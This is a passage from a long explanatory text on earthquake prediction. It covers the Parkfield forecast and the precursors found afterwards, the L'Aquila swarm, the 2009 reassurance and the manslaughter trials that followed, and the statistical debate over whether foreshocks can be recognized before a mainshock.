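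Creep after the earthquake, called afterslip, accounts for some of the slip predicted by the slip-predictable model. Over the following months it released about as much as the earthquake itself, so the two together equaled at least two magnitude 6 earthquakes. But Johnston and colleagues estimate in their magnetic study that, at a loading rate of 33 millimeters a year, a 20-kilometer stretch stores enough slip every 20 years for a magnitude 6.4 earthquake, which is equivalent to about four magnitude 6 earthquakes. The fault had been loading for 38 years. Harris and Arrowsmith suggest that great earthquakes like that of 1857 release most of the remaining slip. If so, moderate earthquakes release only a small part of the slip the fault stores, and there is little reason to expect them to account for all of it.

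### A failed forecast and a successful recording

Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, judged the forecast a failure for reasons besides its date. The earthquake differed in character from the one predicted, and a similar earthquake was to be expected under a simple null hypothesis. They also considered the forecast too vague in several respects to count as a prediction, since an earthquake fitting its general description had a reasonable probability of occurring by chance. In their view, the characteristic earthquake model had already failed comprehensive tests. Newer versions allow for interactions between segments and uncertainty in the parameters, but their additional parameters make them harder to refute.

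Kagan (1997), in *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*, took as the null hypothesis that earthquakes at Parkfield occur at random times and that their sizes follow the Gutenberg-Richter law. Kagan argued that the apparent regularity of the Parkfield earthquakes could be a result of selection, because someone with enough faults and time periods to choose from will find one where random earthquakes happen to be evenly spaced. Under the null hypothesis, the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more starting near Parkfield was less than 1% a year.

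At that rate, however, the chance of at least one earthquake at Parkfield between the start of 1985 and September 2004 would have been less than 18%. A Poisson process with the historical rate of one every 21.9 years gives 59%. How far luck explains the 2004 earthquake therefore depends on whether the historical rate is real or a product of selection. The earthquake was about three times as likely at the historical rate, which is slight evidence for that rate, but it does not support the schedule that Bakun and Lindh derived from the dates of earlier earthquakes.

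Harris and Arrowsmith agreed that simple recurrence models had failed, but they thought the timing of the Parkfield earthquakes might not be completely random. They called the 2004 earthquake the best-recorded in the world to that date and considered the experiment a scientific success. They pointed out that without the optimism about prediction, nobody would have installed so many instruments there or kept them running for two decades.

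In 2004, satellite positioning stations that took a reading every second allowed researchers to follow the change from the slip during the earthquake to the slip that followed. Surveyors had visited the fault too rarely after the 1966 earthquake to separate the two. At some sites the strain caused by the 2004 earthquake had grown by 69% within five minutes. The shaking also varied greatly over short distances, and one station recorded more than twice the acceleration of gravity, among the highest ever measured. Engineers can use such records to decide what range of shaking a building near a fault should withstand, whether or not anyone can predict when an earthquake will happen.

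Both verdicts can be right, because one concerns the forecast and the other the data. Choosing Parkfield required only a high average rate of earthquakes at a known place, and that reasoning was sound. The experiment's main result on precursors was negative, but it was much stronger evidence than the failed searches of the 1970s had produced, because the instruments were already in place near the rupture when the earthquake struck.

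### Signals found afterwards

Researchers found some possible precursors only when they went back through the records. The earliest began in 1993, just after the forecast window closed. Langbein, Gwyther and colleagues (1999) reported in *Slip-rate increase at Parkfield in 1993* that the laser measurements and borehole strainmeter readings had begun to change at a different rate, which lasted at least five years. The magnetic field also began to change faster at several sites, and three earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 to 5 struck between 1992 and 1994.

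A seven-year drought had ended in 1993, so water soaking into the ground might explain the strain, but it could hardly explain the earthquakes or the magnetic changes. Faster slip deep on the fault could explain all three, and it may have hastened the 2004 earthquake. Langbein's team published its finding five years before that earthquake, so the change was not identified in hindsight. But the change did not indicate when an earthquake would occur, and an official who treated it as a warning in 1993 would have waited eleven years.

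Another possible signal came from tremor, a faint, prolonged shaking that originates below the depth of ordinary earthquakes and often accompanies slow slip. Shelly studied tremor from mid-2001 through 2008 in *Possible deep fault slip preceding the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2009). In the three months before the earthquake, tremor was more frequent than usual and migrated in one direction along the fault. Shelly inferred that creep had accelerated about 16 kilometers below the earthquake's starting point, too deep for surface instruments to detect. This is compatible with the strain records, which limit slip near the starting point much more tightly than slip far below it. Shelly found no obvious short-term precursor.

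*Seismic attenuation and stress on the San Andreas Fault at Parkfield* (Malagnini, Nadeau and Parsons, 2024) reports about 120 days of relatively quiet tremor, followed by a burst in the last month before the earthquake. Shelly found elevated tremor in the second and third months before the earthquake, when Malagnini and colleagues found a lull. The two studies may have detected tremor in different ways or covered different parts of the fault, but the disagreement shows how much the supposed precursor depends on which tremor catalog is used.

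Malagnini and colleagues also measured how quickly seismic waves lose energy as they cross the rock beside the fault, using more than 225,000 recordings of 6,851 small earthquakes. Six to eight weeks before the 2004 earthquake, the loss increased for waves of 2 to 5 cycles a second and decreased for waves of 30 to 50. The same pattern appeared on both sides of the fault. They proposed that long cracks were opening and joining up while shorter ones nearby closed, an explanation that resembles the dilatancy theory.

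The change was larger than the errors in the individual measurements, but it preceded only one earthquake and did not appear in the two frequency bands between those that showed it. The researchers knew of no similar case elsewhere. They searched several frequency bands after the earthquake, so the split is a hypothesis to test against the next one.

### Waiting for the next one

The next test of the recurrence pattern may come soon. Adding the old average interval of 22 years to 2004 gives 2026, while the average of all six intervals, 24.6 years, gives 2029. No magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield had made the news by early December 2026. *Earthquake swarm rocks California* (Sanders, 2026) reported a magnitude 5.1 earthquake near Pinnacles National Park on November 19. That location is roughly 100 kilometers northwest of Parkfield, well outside the Parkfield segment.

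One forecast of the next Parkfield earthquake has already failed. In 2020 Sebastiani and Malagnini published a method that tracks how widely the center of each day's small earthquakes moves along the fault. In retrospect it accurately "predicted" the 2004 earthquake, but this showed only that the method could fit an earthquake whose date was already known. They used it to forecast the next one for mid-2024 and sent colleagues an update every two or three months. By early 2024 their forecast window was seven days wide, but no magnitude 6 earthquake came that year.

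Malagnini and colleagues reported in 2024 that tremor had again been quiet for about 120 days and had then picked up, much as they had found before the 2004 earthquake. They said they could not prove that this was a precursor. More than two years later, no earthquake had followed, so a warning based on the 2004 pattern would have been a false alarm.

The split in wave energy loss had not reappeared by the end of 2023. Live Science's *Part of the San Andreas fault may be gearing up* quotes Malagnini as saying, "We are waiting." He and his colleagues suggested that the next earthquake might be more than eight weeks away, or that it might start somewhere else, perhaps near the 1966 starting point, and so produce no split. The second explanation weakens any future test, since an earthquake without the signal could be explained as having started elsewhere.

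Malagnini and colleagues still expected the current interval to be close to 22 years. They attributed the 38-year wait before 2004 mainly to the Coalinga earthquake and pointed out that no nearby earthquake had disturbed the fault since. Like Bakun and Lindh's treatment of 1934, this explains away the interval that does not fit and keeps the regular schedule. It also requires Coalinga to have delayed the Parkfield earthquake by about 16 years, far longer than the few years that stress calculations support.

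Without that exception, the six intervals allow a wide range of dates. The following estimates start from December 2026:

| Basis | Chance of a magnitude 6 within one year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal distribution fitted to the six intervals | 8% | 62% |
| Poisson process with the same average interval | 4% | 33% |
| Kagan's null hypothesis | Less than 1% | Less than 10% |

The lognormal distribution's shape factor rose from 0.35 before 2004 to 0.40, so the latest interval made the sequence look less regular. An earthquake in 2027 would fit the old 22-year average well, but it would favor the lognormal distribution over a Poisson process by only about two to one.

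## L'Aquila: the swarm, the reassurance and the trial, from 2009

At Parkfield, the USGS had decided in advance which signals would justify a public warning and what probability to state in it. Italian officials had no such warning scale in early 2009, when a swarm of small earthquakes alarmed L'Aquila, a city in the mountains northeast of Rome. A local technician was predicting larger earthquakes from radon measurements, and a senior official told residents there was no danger. On April 6 an earthquake killed 309 people. A court later convicted seven scientists and officials of manslaughter, mainly over what residents had been told the week before the earthquake.

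### The swarm and the radon predictions

Italy's 2004 hazard map showed L'Aquila in a belt about 30 kilometers wide along the central Apennines that was among the most dangerous parts of the country for earthquakes. Seismologists knew less about the Paganica fault, which broke in 2009. According to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, geologists had mapped it only roughly, and the national database of earthquake sources left it out. The region's more active faults each produce a large earthquake every 500 to 2,000 years on average. The map was therefore useful for deciding what buildings should withstand, but not for judging whether residents should worry in a particular month.

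*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* dates the start of the swarm to October 2008. The swarm intensified in the new year, and more than 100 tremors struck near the city in March 2009. Buildings cracked, and schools often closed as a precaution. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, the largest shocks reached only about magnitude 2.5 until March 30, when a magnitude 4.1 shock struck.

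Giampaolo Giuliani was a technician at the Gran Sasso physics laboratory, under a mountain near the city. He had no official role in earthquake monitoring, but since 2000 he had been measuring radon with a gamma-ray detector he had designed. He claimed that radon rose before earthquakes, and the media reported several of his predictions. The international commission counted at least two as false alarms, on February 17 and March 30. The second was for Sulmona, a town about 55 kilometers southeast of L'Aquila. The warning frightened residents, but no damaging earthquake followed.

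The commission interviewed Giuliani in May 2009 and found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the April earthquake. Acting on the Sulmona warning would have meant evacuating the wrong town a week before the earthquake. Predicting an unspecified tremor near L'Aquila would have proved little, because if 100 tremors a month occurred at random, 96% of days would have at least one. The commission was also not convinced that Giuliani's readings correlated with earthquakes, since he had no quantitative procedure for distinguishing anomalies from ordinary variation.

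Radon had been a candidate precursor since the Tashkent earthquake of 1966, and researchers have reported 125 changes in radon associated with 86 earthquakes. But the reports cover distances of up to 1,000 kilometers, lead times from hours to months, and magnitudes from less than 1.5 to 7.9, with no significant correlation among the three. Radon has a half-life of 3.8 days, so less than half a percent is left after a month, and the gas cannot travel far from its source. Only about 10% of the recorded anomalies came before an earthquake. Decades of records from Iceland and the San Andreas fault do not support radon as a precursor either.

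### What the experts said and what residents heard

Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, responded to the magnitude 4.1 shock by calling a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the government on hazards. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that in a wiretapped call Bertolaso described the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public. (A court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial in 2016.)

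The meeting took place in L'Aquila on March 31. Six experts attended:

- Franco Barberi, a volcanologist and the commission's acting president
- Enzo Boschi, president of the National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV)
- Giulio Selvaggi, director of the National Earthquake Center
- Claudio Eva, a geophysicist at the University of Genoa
- Gian Michele Calvi, an earthquake engineer
- Mauro Dolce, head of the Civil Protection Department's seismic risk office

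Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, also took part.

Accounts of the experts' conclusions differ. The international commission quotes them as finding "no reason to say" that a series of small earthquakes is a "sure precursor" of a strong one. Eos reports their main conclusion was that a major earthquake was unlikely but could not be excluded. Physics World writes that they reportedly concluded that a swarm did not increase the risk. The first two statements are correct. The third would be wrong, because a magnitude 4.1 shock temporarily raises the chance of a larger earthquake, though only to a low level.

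Residents could not learn from any of these statements how much more dangerous that week was than any other, or what to do if they lived in a weak building. The officials wanted a simpler message. According to the draft minutes, quoted by Blitz Quotidiano, the region's civil protection councillor, Daniela Stati, thanked the experts at the end of the meeting for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

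De Bernardinis recorded a television interview a few hours before the meeting, and it aired afterwards. He said that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger", because the tremors were continuously discharging energy. He called the situation favorable and said he had told the mayor the same. The trial record, Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione* (2012), identifies this as the mayor of Sulmona, where Giuliani's warning had just caused alarm. Viewers had no way of knowing that the interview was recorded before the meeting and so could not be a summary of it.

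De Bernardinis's claim that there was no danger was itself an unsupported prediction, made in response to another unsupported prediction. The international commission calls a statement that no large earthquake will occur an "anti-alarm", and it can fail just as an alarm can.

Two more shocks, both below magnitude 4, struck at about 11 p.m. on April 5 and 1 a.m. on April 6. At 3:32 a.m. the magnitude 6.3 mainshock broke about 18 kilometers of the Paganica fault. It destroyed about 20,000 buildings or left them uninhabitable, injured at least 1,500 people and drove more than 65,000 from their homes.

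### Why the tremors did not make the city safer

Small earthquakes do release stored energy, but far too little to support the energy-discharge idea. It would take about 2,000 shocks of magnitude 4.1 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3.

The many smaller tremors hardly change the total. If b is 1, earthquakes one magnitude unit smaller are ten times as common, but each releases about 1/32 of the energy, so together they release about a third as much. All the lower magnitude ranges combined therefore add about half as much energy as the top one. By this estimate, the whole swarm released less than a thousandth of the mainshock's energy. A fault that had been storing strain for centuries would have been about as close to failure after the swarm as before it.

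A small earthquake relieves stress on the patch of fault that slips but adds stress to some of the rock nearby, which can bring other patches closer to failure. This is one reason earthquakes cluster. The swarm was therefore a reason to raise the estimated chance of a large earthquake slightly, but De Bernardinis had told people the opposite.

### How likely a large earthquake was

*Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2009) gives a 2% to 5% chance that a moderate earthquake will be followed by one at least as large. Most of these later earthquakes are only slightly larger. With a b-value of 1, about one in 160 earthquakes above magnitude 4.1 reaches 6.3. The magnitude 4.1 shock on March 30 therefore implied a chance of between one in 8,000 and one in 3,200 that an earthquake as large as the April mainshock would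 follow.

A single fault with a recurrence interval of 1,000 years has about a one-in-52,000 chance of breaking in any given week. If the 2% to 5% covers about a week, the shock made a large earthquake roughly 7 to 16 times as likely as usual. These figures are rough because the calculation ignores the swarm's other shocks and other nearby faults, but better models give a similar picture. The international commission found that short-term models can raise the estimated probability of a large earthquake by a factor of 100 or more, but that it typically stays below 1% a day.

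Whether such an increase justifies an evacuation depends on the costs. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *Are short-term evacuations warranted?*, combined a forecast of shaking with estimates of the resulting losses and compared those losses with the cost of acting. In its simplest form, the rule is to evacuate when

P × L > C

where P is the probability of the earthquake during the evacuation, L the loss the evacuation would prevent if the earthquake struck, and C its cost. They concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective, even in a case like L'Aquila.

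By a rough calculation, evacuating residents for the week after March 30 would have cost more than it was worth. The earthquake killed about one person for every 210 it displaced. If the chance of such an earthquake that week was one in 3,200, an average resident's chance of dying in it was about one in 670,000. If a government will spend €2 million to save a life, evacuating that resident is worth about €3. Lodging alone would cost many times that, and the conclusion would hold even if the forecast were ten times too low.

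People in the weakest buildings faced a much higher risk than the average, however, so van Stiphout and colleagues recommended aiming future measures at those buildings and at buildings on the poorest soil. Their result also concerns evacuations, which are expensive. A family can spend a few hours in its car after a frightening shock at very little expense, and this could be a sensible precaution for someone in a fragile old house. The criminal case was about people who had supposedly given up that precaution.

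### The convictions of 2012

In August 2009, a group of L'Aquila citizens filed a complaint against the seven participants. The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, set out the charges in a 224-page document, and in May 2011 a judge ordered a trial for negligent manslaughter and injury. Nature (2011) reported that the charges concerned how the experts had evaluated and communicated the risk. Picuti accused them of giving the public "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information". Many scientists abroad believed instead that Italy was prosecuting seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake. About 5,200 researchers signed a petition in their support, according to the United Nations disaster risk office, UNDRR.

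The trial lasted 13 months. In October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecution had requested. In 943 pages of written reasons, Billi found that the experts had assessed the risk superficially and that its reassuring result had persuaded people to stay indoors. He called their guilt "particularly high" because they had taken part uncritically in Bertolaso's media operation.

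The finding of negligence depended on the difference between predicting an earthquake and assessing a risk. Nobody could have known that an earthquake would strike on April 6. But risk also depends on how many people live in a place and how well its buildings withstand shaking, and experts could have discussed both without any precursor.

Billi also had to find that words had caused deaths. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, calls this "psychic causation", in which one person's statement leads another to make a fatal decision. The trial court relied on the theory of social representations, a social psychology theory of how groups turn information into shared beliefs. On this view, the authority of the state's scientists had displaced a local habit of going outside after a tremor. The prosecution named 29 people who would normally have left their homes that night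 but stayed in and died.

This was the prosecution's best argument, because it did not require anyone to have foreseen the earthquake. Residents already had an easy way to protect themselves, and some stopped using it after the state arranged a meeting to calm them. *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"* (Etienne and Palermo, 2012) argued that the case was about how public officials communicate risk. In *Communicating earthquake risk to the public*, Alexander (2014) likewise thought much of the foreign reaction was misguided because it relied on incomplete, second-hand information. Franco Gabrielli, who had succeeded Bertolaso, and a colleague disputed Alexander's reasoning in *Comment on "Communicating earthquake risk to the public"* (Gabrielli and Bucci, 2015), objecting that it drew in the whole civil protection service.

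It is hard to know what the 29 would have done without the reassurance. The last foreshock came about two and a half hours before the earthquake, on an early April night in the mountains, and some people who went outside after it might have been back in bed by 3:32. Relatives could testify about a victim's habits, but they were recalling them after the disaster, when they knew that staying indoors had been fatal.

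### The appeal and the final ruling

The appeal began in L'Aquila on October 10, 2014, before three judges. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, the scientists' lawyers argued that nobody had proved a causal link between the meeting and the victims' behavior, that the scientists' opinions had been correct, and that the scientists were not responsible for what De Bernardinis said. Selvaggi told the court that he had shown the meeting a hazard map with L'Aquila in purple, the color for the highest hazard, and that he would say the same again.

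The interview was recorded before the meeting, so the statement in it could not have come from the meeting, which helped the scientists. Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues made a similar argument in *The l'Aquila trial*, finding that the message of reassurance came neither from the meeting nor from INGV's official reports. They also accused the trial court of misusing scientific results to suggest that the experts should have treated them as a way to predict a large earthquake. Several of these researchers were not neutral, because they worked at INGV, whose former president was a defendant, but anyone can check the order of events they described.

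On November 10 the judges cleared the six experts, ruling that no crime had taken place. The judges upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 of the 29 deaths and acquitted him of the other 16. They cut his sentence from six years to two and suspended it. According to The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*, the court found that only De Bernardinis's words could be linked to what some of the victims did.

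The court's written reasons differed from Billi's in two main ways. Crispi explains that the judges used generalizations from ordinary experience, instead of the theory of social representations, to decide whether words had influenced the victims. It is a matter of common experience that people who hear a senior official say on television that there is no danger may stay indoors, but it is much harder to show that a discussion they did not attend influenced them. The judges also held that the March 31 gathering had not met the legal requirements for a session of the Major Risks Commission, which weakened the argument that the experts had neglected the commission's official duties.

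People outside the courtroom shouted "shame" and said the state had acquitted itself. Romolo Como, who led the prosecution on appeal, thought it "simplistic" to put all the responsibility for public communication on De Bernardinis and his department. Lucile Jones of the USGS, who had studied the Haicheng foreshocks, told Physics World that the outcome seemed appropriate because the scientists' analysis had been technically correct. But she did not think it vindicated how seismologists worked, and said they must take responsibility for how others receive their information.

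Jones's distinction fits the evidence well. The experts' main scientific conclusion was sound and could not have led anyone to stay indoors until an official misstated it. But the experts followed poor practice, whether or not it was criminal, by agreeing to advise at a meeting that officials wanted to use for reassurance and by leaving others to explain the result.

The Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, ended the criminal case on November 20, 2015. It can review only the legal basis of a decision, not the facts. The court rejected all the appeals by the prosecution and the victims' families, INGV reported, which made the six acquittals final. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

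### Damages and the victims' own choices

The trial court had also awarded provisional damages to victims' families. Blitz Quotidiano reported in 2015 that the Civil Protection Department had demanded €7.8 million back after the six acquittals on appeal.

Other families had chosen in 2010 to sue the prime minister's office rather than join the criminal case. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families* reports that the civil court in L'Aquila awarded 30 plaintiffs €8 million because of De Bernardinis's reassurances. The court ruled that the prime minister's office should have supervised him, and that his words led people to stay at home instead of sheltering outside.

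Other civil judges blamed the victims for staying inside. In October 2022, a court cut the damages for 24 deaths in a collapsed city-center building by 30% because the victims had not left after the shocks at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., according to ANSA's *Shock after L'Aquila quake civil ruling blames victims* (2022). The case was against the builder's heirs, two ministries and the city. In July 2024, an appeal court upheld a ruling that the families of seven students who died should receive nothing from the prime minister's office, and ordered the families to pay about €14,000 in legal costs, according to ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024).

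These rulings are hard to reconcile, though a judge could distinguish them by whether each victim had heard the reassurance and relied on it. De Bernardinis had told the whole city that the tremors were a favorable sign, so it seems harsh to call residents imprudent for acting as if that were true. The judges who ruled against the victims also expected more caution from them than the government had advised. On the numbers available at the time, an ordinary resident who went back to bed after the 1 a.m. shock was taking a very small risk.

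### The international commission's findings

Two weeks after the earthquake, the Italian government authorized the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting to report on what science could offer and how officials should use it. Thomas Jordan of the University of Southern California chaired the commission. Bertolaso appointed its members and, with Dolce, briefed them on their task. Barberi and Boschi later advised them. The commission was therefore not well placed to judge the conduct of the people at the March 31 meeting, which was also outside its mandate. Its conclusions about precursors rest on published research from many countries. The commission released its main findings in October 2009 and its full report in 2011.

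The commission concluded that the search for "diagnostic" precursors, signals that reveal the time, place and size of a coming earthquake with high probability, had not yet produced a successful short-term prediction method. Some of the evidence came from L'Aquila. Two laser strainmeters deep in the Gran Sasso laboratory, about 20 kilometers from the epicenter, had recorded nothing unusual. Their data limit any slip beforehand at the earthquake's starting point to less than one two-millionth of the mainshock, equivalent to an earthquake of about magnitude 2.1. This is close to the limit from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake. A magnetic station only 6 kilometers from the L'Aquila epicenter also found no precursor. Researchers reported that satellite signals, warmer ground and changes in a spring had preceded the earthquake, but they identified all of these afterwards.

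The commission also compared Parkfield with two other sites that scientists had chosen because of regular recurrence and then monitored for precursors. In the Mudurnu Valley in Turkey, researchers had expected an earthquake 15 to 21 years after the one in 1967, but the next large rupture came in 1999, on a neighboring part of the fault. In the Tokai region of Japan, the last great earthquake had struck in 1854 and the estimated average interval was 117 years, but the expected earthquake had still not occurred.

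Pattern-recognition methods such as M8 did somewhat better. In prospective tests through mid-2010, the methods tested on more than ten target earthquakes did statistically significantly better than a forecast based on long-term rates. But they raised the probability of an earthquake only two- to fourfold, 30% to 70% of their alarms were false, and critics disputed the baseline forecast.

The commission was "not optimistic" that diagnostic precursors would make prediction practical soon, though it thought physical measurements might eventually improve probabilistic forecasts. In the meantime, it recommended operational earthquake forecasting, in which an official body continually updates and publishes the probabilities of damaging earthquakes, in quiet periods as well as during swarms. INGV had shown that part of this was feasible by producing daily forecasts of the L'Aquila aftershocks from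 April 7, 2009, as a scientific test. The forecasts tracked the sequence reliably.

Regularly publishing earthquake probabilities would address several of the failures at L'Aquila. The commission warned that a lack of official information encourages amateur predictions and rumors. If residents could have compared the week's probability with the usual one, they could have judged Giuliani's warnings against those figures, and an official would have found it harder to claim that there was no danger. The commission also wanted officials to weigh costs and benefits in advance and decide what probability would trigger each kind of action, so they would not have to improvise under public pressure. It recommended testing the models continuously against future earthquakes and using social science research to decide how to present the results.

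The commission acknowledged that nobody had convincingly shown that short-term forecasts helped civil protection more than long-term hazard maps and building codes did. None of the six countries it surveyed, including Japan and the United States, had a national system that regularly updated such forecasts. Italian scientists had built Italy's first official system by 2014. Even with such a system, officials in L'Aquila would have had to explain a chance of perhaps one in several thousand to people whose walls were cracking.

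## Whether foreshocks can be recognized in time, and how officials use them

The tremors near L'Aquila could be identified as foreshocks only after the mainshock struck. A week earlier, the experts had no way to tell them from the many swarms that die out. Mignan (2014), in *The debate on the prognostic value of earthquake foreshocks*, writes that foreshocks have long seemed the most promising sign for predicting earthquakes. He cites two evacuations that people credit to them, at Haicheng in 1975 and in the Kozani-Grevena area of Greece in 1995. Whether officials can use foreshocks more regularly depends on how often a larger earthquake follows a small one, and on whether anything about the small one indicates that a larger one is coming.

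### Two different rates

Although many large earthquakes have foreshocks, few small earthquakes turn out to be foreshocks. *Pervasive Foreshock Activity Across Southern California* (Trugman and Ross, 2019) reports foreshocks before 72% of mainshocks, and notes that earlier researchers had generally found them before less than half. *Real-time discrimination of earthquake foreshocks and aftershocks* (Gulia and Wiemer, 2019) gives a typical chance of 5% that a larger earthquake will follow a moderate one within five days and 10 kilometers.

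A simple calculation shows how both rates can be right. Suppose b is 1 and an earthquake of any size has a 5% chance of triggering a larger one. For each earthquake of magnitude 7 or more, the region has about 900 between magnitude 4 and 5, 90 between 5 and 6, and nine between 6 and 7. A magnitude 4 earthquake has a one-in-20,000 chance of triggering a magnitude 7, compared with one in 200 for a magnitude 6. But smaller earthquakes are so much more common that each of the three groups precedes about 12% of the magnitude 7 earthquakes. About a third of the magnitude 7 earthquakes therefore have a foreshock, while only one in 2,900 of the earthquakes between magnitude 4 and 7 leads to a magnitude 7.

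If the network also records earthquakes down to magnitude 3, the share of large earthquakes with a recorded foreshock rises to nearly half. But only about one in 22,000 of the smaller earthquakes is followed by a large one, so the typical small earthquake becomes a weaker warning.

Published estimates of the second rate vary. Mignan quotes a 0.8% chance that a magnitude 6 earthquake will follow a magnitude 4 within a week. The 5% figure and a b-value of 1 imply about 0.05%, because only one in 100 of the larger earthquakes would be at least two magnitude units larger. Both figures are too low to justify a general evacuation.

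### Preparation or triggering

Seismologists have two main explanations for foreshocks. The first is that some process prepares the fault for the mainshock. For example, the fault may begin to slip slowly around the place where the mainshock will start, adding stress to small patches nearby until they break. The foreshocks are then by-products of the preparation and could reveal that a large earthquake is coming. The second explanation is that earthquakes simply trigger one another, and a foreshock is an earthquake that happened to trigger a larger one. Both processes can operate in the same sequence, along with others such as fluids moving through the rock.

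ETAS, the standard model of how earthquakes trigger one another, produces foreshocks without any preparatory process on the fault. In *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?*, Prabowo, Lippiello and colleagues (2026) ran the model with settings that earlier researchers had checked against southern California's earthquakes. In their model, a magnitude 5 earthquake directly triggers an average of 1.5 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more. By the Gutenberg-Richter law, each of these has about a one-in-130 chance of exceeding magnitude 5. The chance of directly triggering a larger earthquake is therefore about 1.1%, and including aftershocks of aftershocks raises it to about 1.4%. The same calculation for a magnitude 3 earthquake gives 4.5%. Neither result depends on how close the fault is to a large rupture.

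The model also reproduces patterns that look like preparation for a mainshock. When researchers line up many mainshocks and average the activity before them, the rate of earthquakes rises roughly in inverse proportion to the time remaining. *Mainshocks are aftershocks of conditional foreshocks* derives this "inverse Omori law" from ETAS. Aftershocks are most frequent soon after the earthquake that triggers them, so a triggered mainshock is most likely to come soon after its trigger, and across many mainshocks the triggers cluster just before them. Foreshocks in the model also move toward the mainshock's location as the time of the mainshock approaches.

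Helmstetter and Sornette (2003), in *Foreshocks Explained by Cascades of Triggered Seismicity*, tested such predictions on more than 22,000 southern California earthquakes from 1932 to 2000. One prediction was that large shocks become unusually common among the foreshocks as the mainshock approaches. A shift toward larger earthquakes before a mainshock therefore does not prove preparation either.

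If preparation matters, the clearest evidence should be foreshocks that the ETAS model does not predict. The size of the foreshocks seems to help little in predicting the mainshock's size. Page, Felzer and Michael (2014) reached this conclusion in *Foreshocks Are Not Predictive of Future Earthquake Size*, and Shearer and Chen (2015), in *Analysis of Foreshock Sequences in California and Implications for Earthquake Triggering*, also found that foreshock properties do not reliably predict the mainshock's magnitude.

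### From 72% to 19% in southern California

Laboratory experiments and theories of how ruptures start suggest that nearly every earthquake should have foreshocks. Trugman and Ross suspected that most foreshocks were too small to appear in ordinary catalogs. They used a catalog of southern California earthquakes from 2008 to 2017, which computers had compiled by searching old recordings for signals resembling those of known earthquakes. For each mainshock of magnitude 4 or more, they compared the number of earthquakes shortly beforehand with the usual local rate. Activity was significantly higher before 72% of the mainshocks, and the increase typically lasted 16.6 days.

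The null hypothesis in the earlier analysis was a constant rate of earthquakes, which ignores clustering. Van den Ende and Ampuero (2020), in *On the statistical significance of foreshock sequences in Southern California*, reanalyzed the data with a null hypothesis that allowed for more bursts. They found significantly raised activity before only 15 of 46 mainshocks, or 33%. The share fell to 18% after they accounted for how often similar increases occurred at other times.

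Their method still assumed that the intervals between earthquakes are independent, which is false during an aftershock sequence. Other seismologists therefore tested the catalog against ETAS. They fitted the model to the earthquakes in a box 20 kilometers wide around each of 53 mainshocks, then compared the number of earthquakes in every 20-day period with the number expected under the model. Ten of the mainshocks (19%) followed a period of activity that had less than a 1% chance of occurring under ETAS. In seven of those ten places, anomalies at least as strong were fairly common at other times, which left three mainshocks with a distinctive signal.

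| Null hypothesis | Mainshocks with unusual activity beforehand |
|---|---|
| Constant local rate | 72% |
| Random intervals that allow bursts | 33% |
| The same, allowing for similar increases at other times | 18% |
| ETAS | 19% |
| ETAS, counting only anomalies that were rare at other times | 6% |

Eos reports that Khan and colleagues (2025) investigated why estimates of the foreshock rate in southern California range from 19% to 72%. They found that simply counting small earthquakes near a large one gives a high rate, whether or not the catalog includes the tiniest shocks. Statistical definitions work better, but the result depends on how the researcher describes normal earthquake activity.

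The lower figures do not rule out a preparatory process. If ETAS were exactly right, a 1% threshold should flag about one mainshock in 100, but it flagged ten in 53. Some faults may have been slipping slowly, or ETAS may describe ordinary triggering imperfectly. *Increased earthquake rate prior to mainshocks* (2023) examined periods of 1 to 40 days before southern California mainshocks and found more activity than ETAS could fully reproduce. *The Relevance of Foreshocks in Earthquake Triggering*, by Lippiello and colleagues, made a similar claim for several regions, and Shearer and Chen found that common triggering models poorly reproduced the rate of foreshocks in California.

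Zhuang and Sornette think claims that foreshocks are more common than models predict depend heavily on method. For example, networks miss many small earthquakes right after a large one, and a model fitted to those incomplete records will produce too few aftershocks and hence too few foreshocks. A researcher may also fit the model to a quiet period and then apply it to an active one. The disagreement is now about a modest excess of foreshocks beyond the many that the model already produces.

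### Why studies keep disagreeing

Mignan compared 37 studies published between 1982 and 2013 to look for a pattern in their disagreement. Of their 41 results, 23 favored preparation and 18 favored triggering. Studies tended to favor preparation when they counted foreshocks more than three magnitude units below the mainshock, and triggering when they did not. Among the 36 data points that included such small foreshocks, only two favored triggering.

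The explanation may be that larger foreshocks are too few to reveal a pattern. Before the Haicheng earthquake and two large California earthquakes of the 1990s, almost all recorded foreshocks were more than three magnitude units smaller than the mainshock. Mignan therefore recommended combining data on very small earthquakes with statistics from many mainshocks.

But the studies that supported preparation mostly examined single sequences, which researchers choose for close study because they had striking foreshocks. Mignan also gave all 37 studies equal weight. The later southern California studies roughly followed his recommendations, using a detailed catalog and dozens of mainshocks, and found that most mainshocks had no foreshock activity beyond what ETAS predicts. However, they mainly covered moderate earthquakes, so they provide weaker evidence about earthquakes of magnitude 8 or 9.

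Prabowo and colleagues examined another source of disagreement, the method for deciding which earthquakes belong together. A common method, nearest-neighbor declustering, gives each pair of earthquakes a "distance."

η = t × r^D × 10^(−bm)

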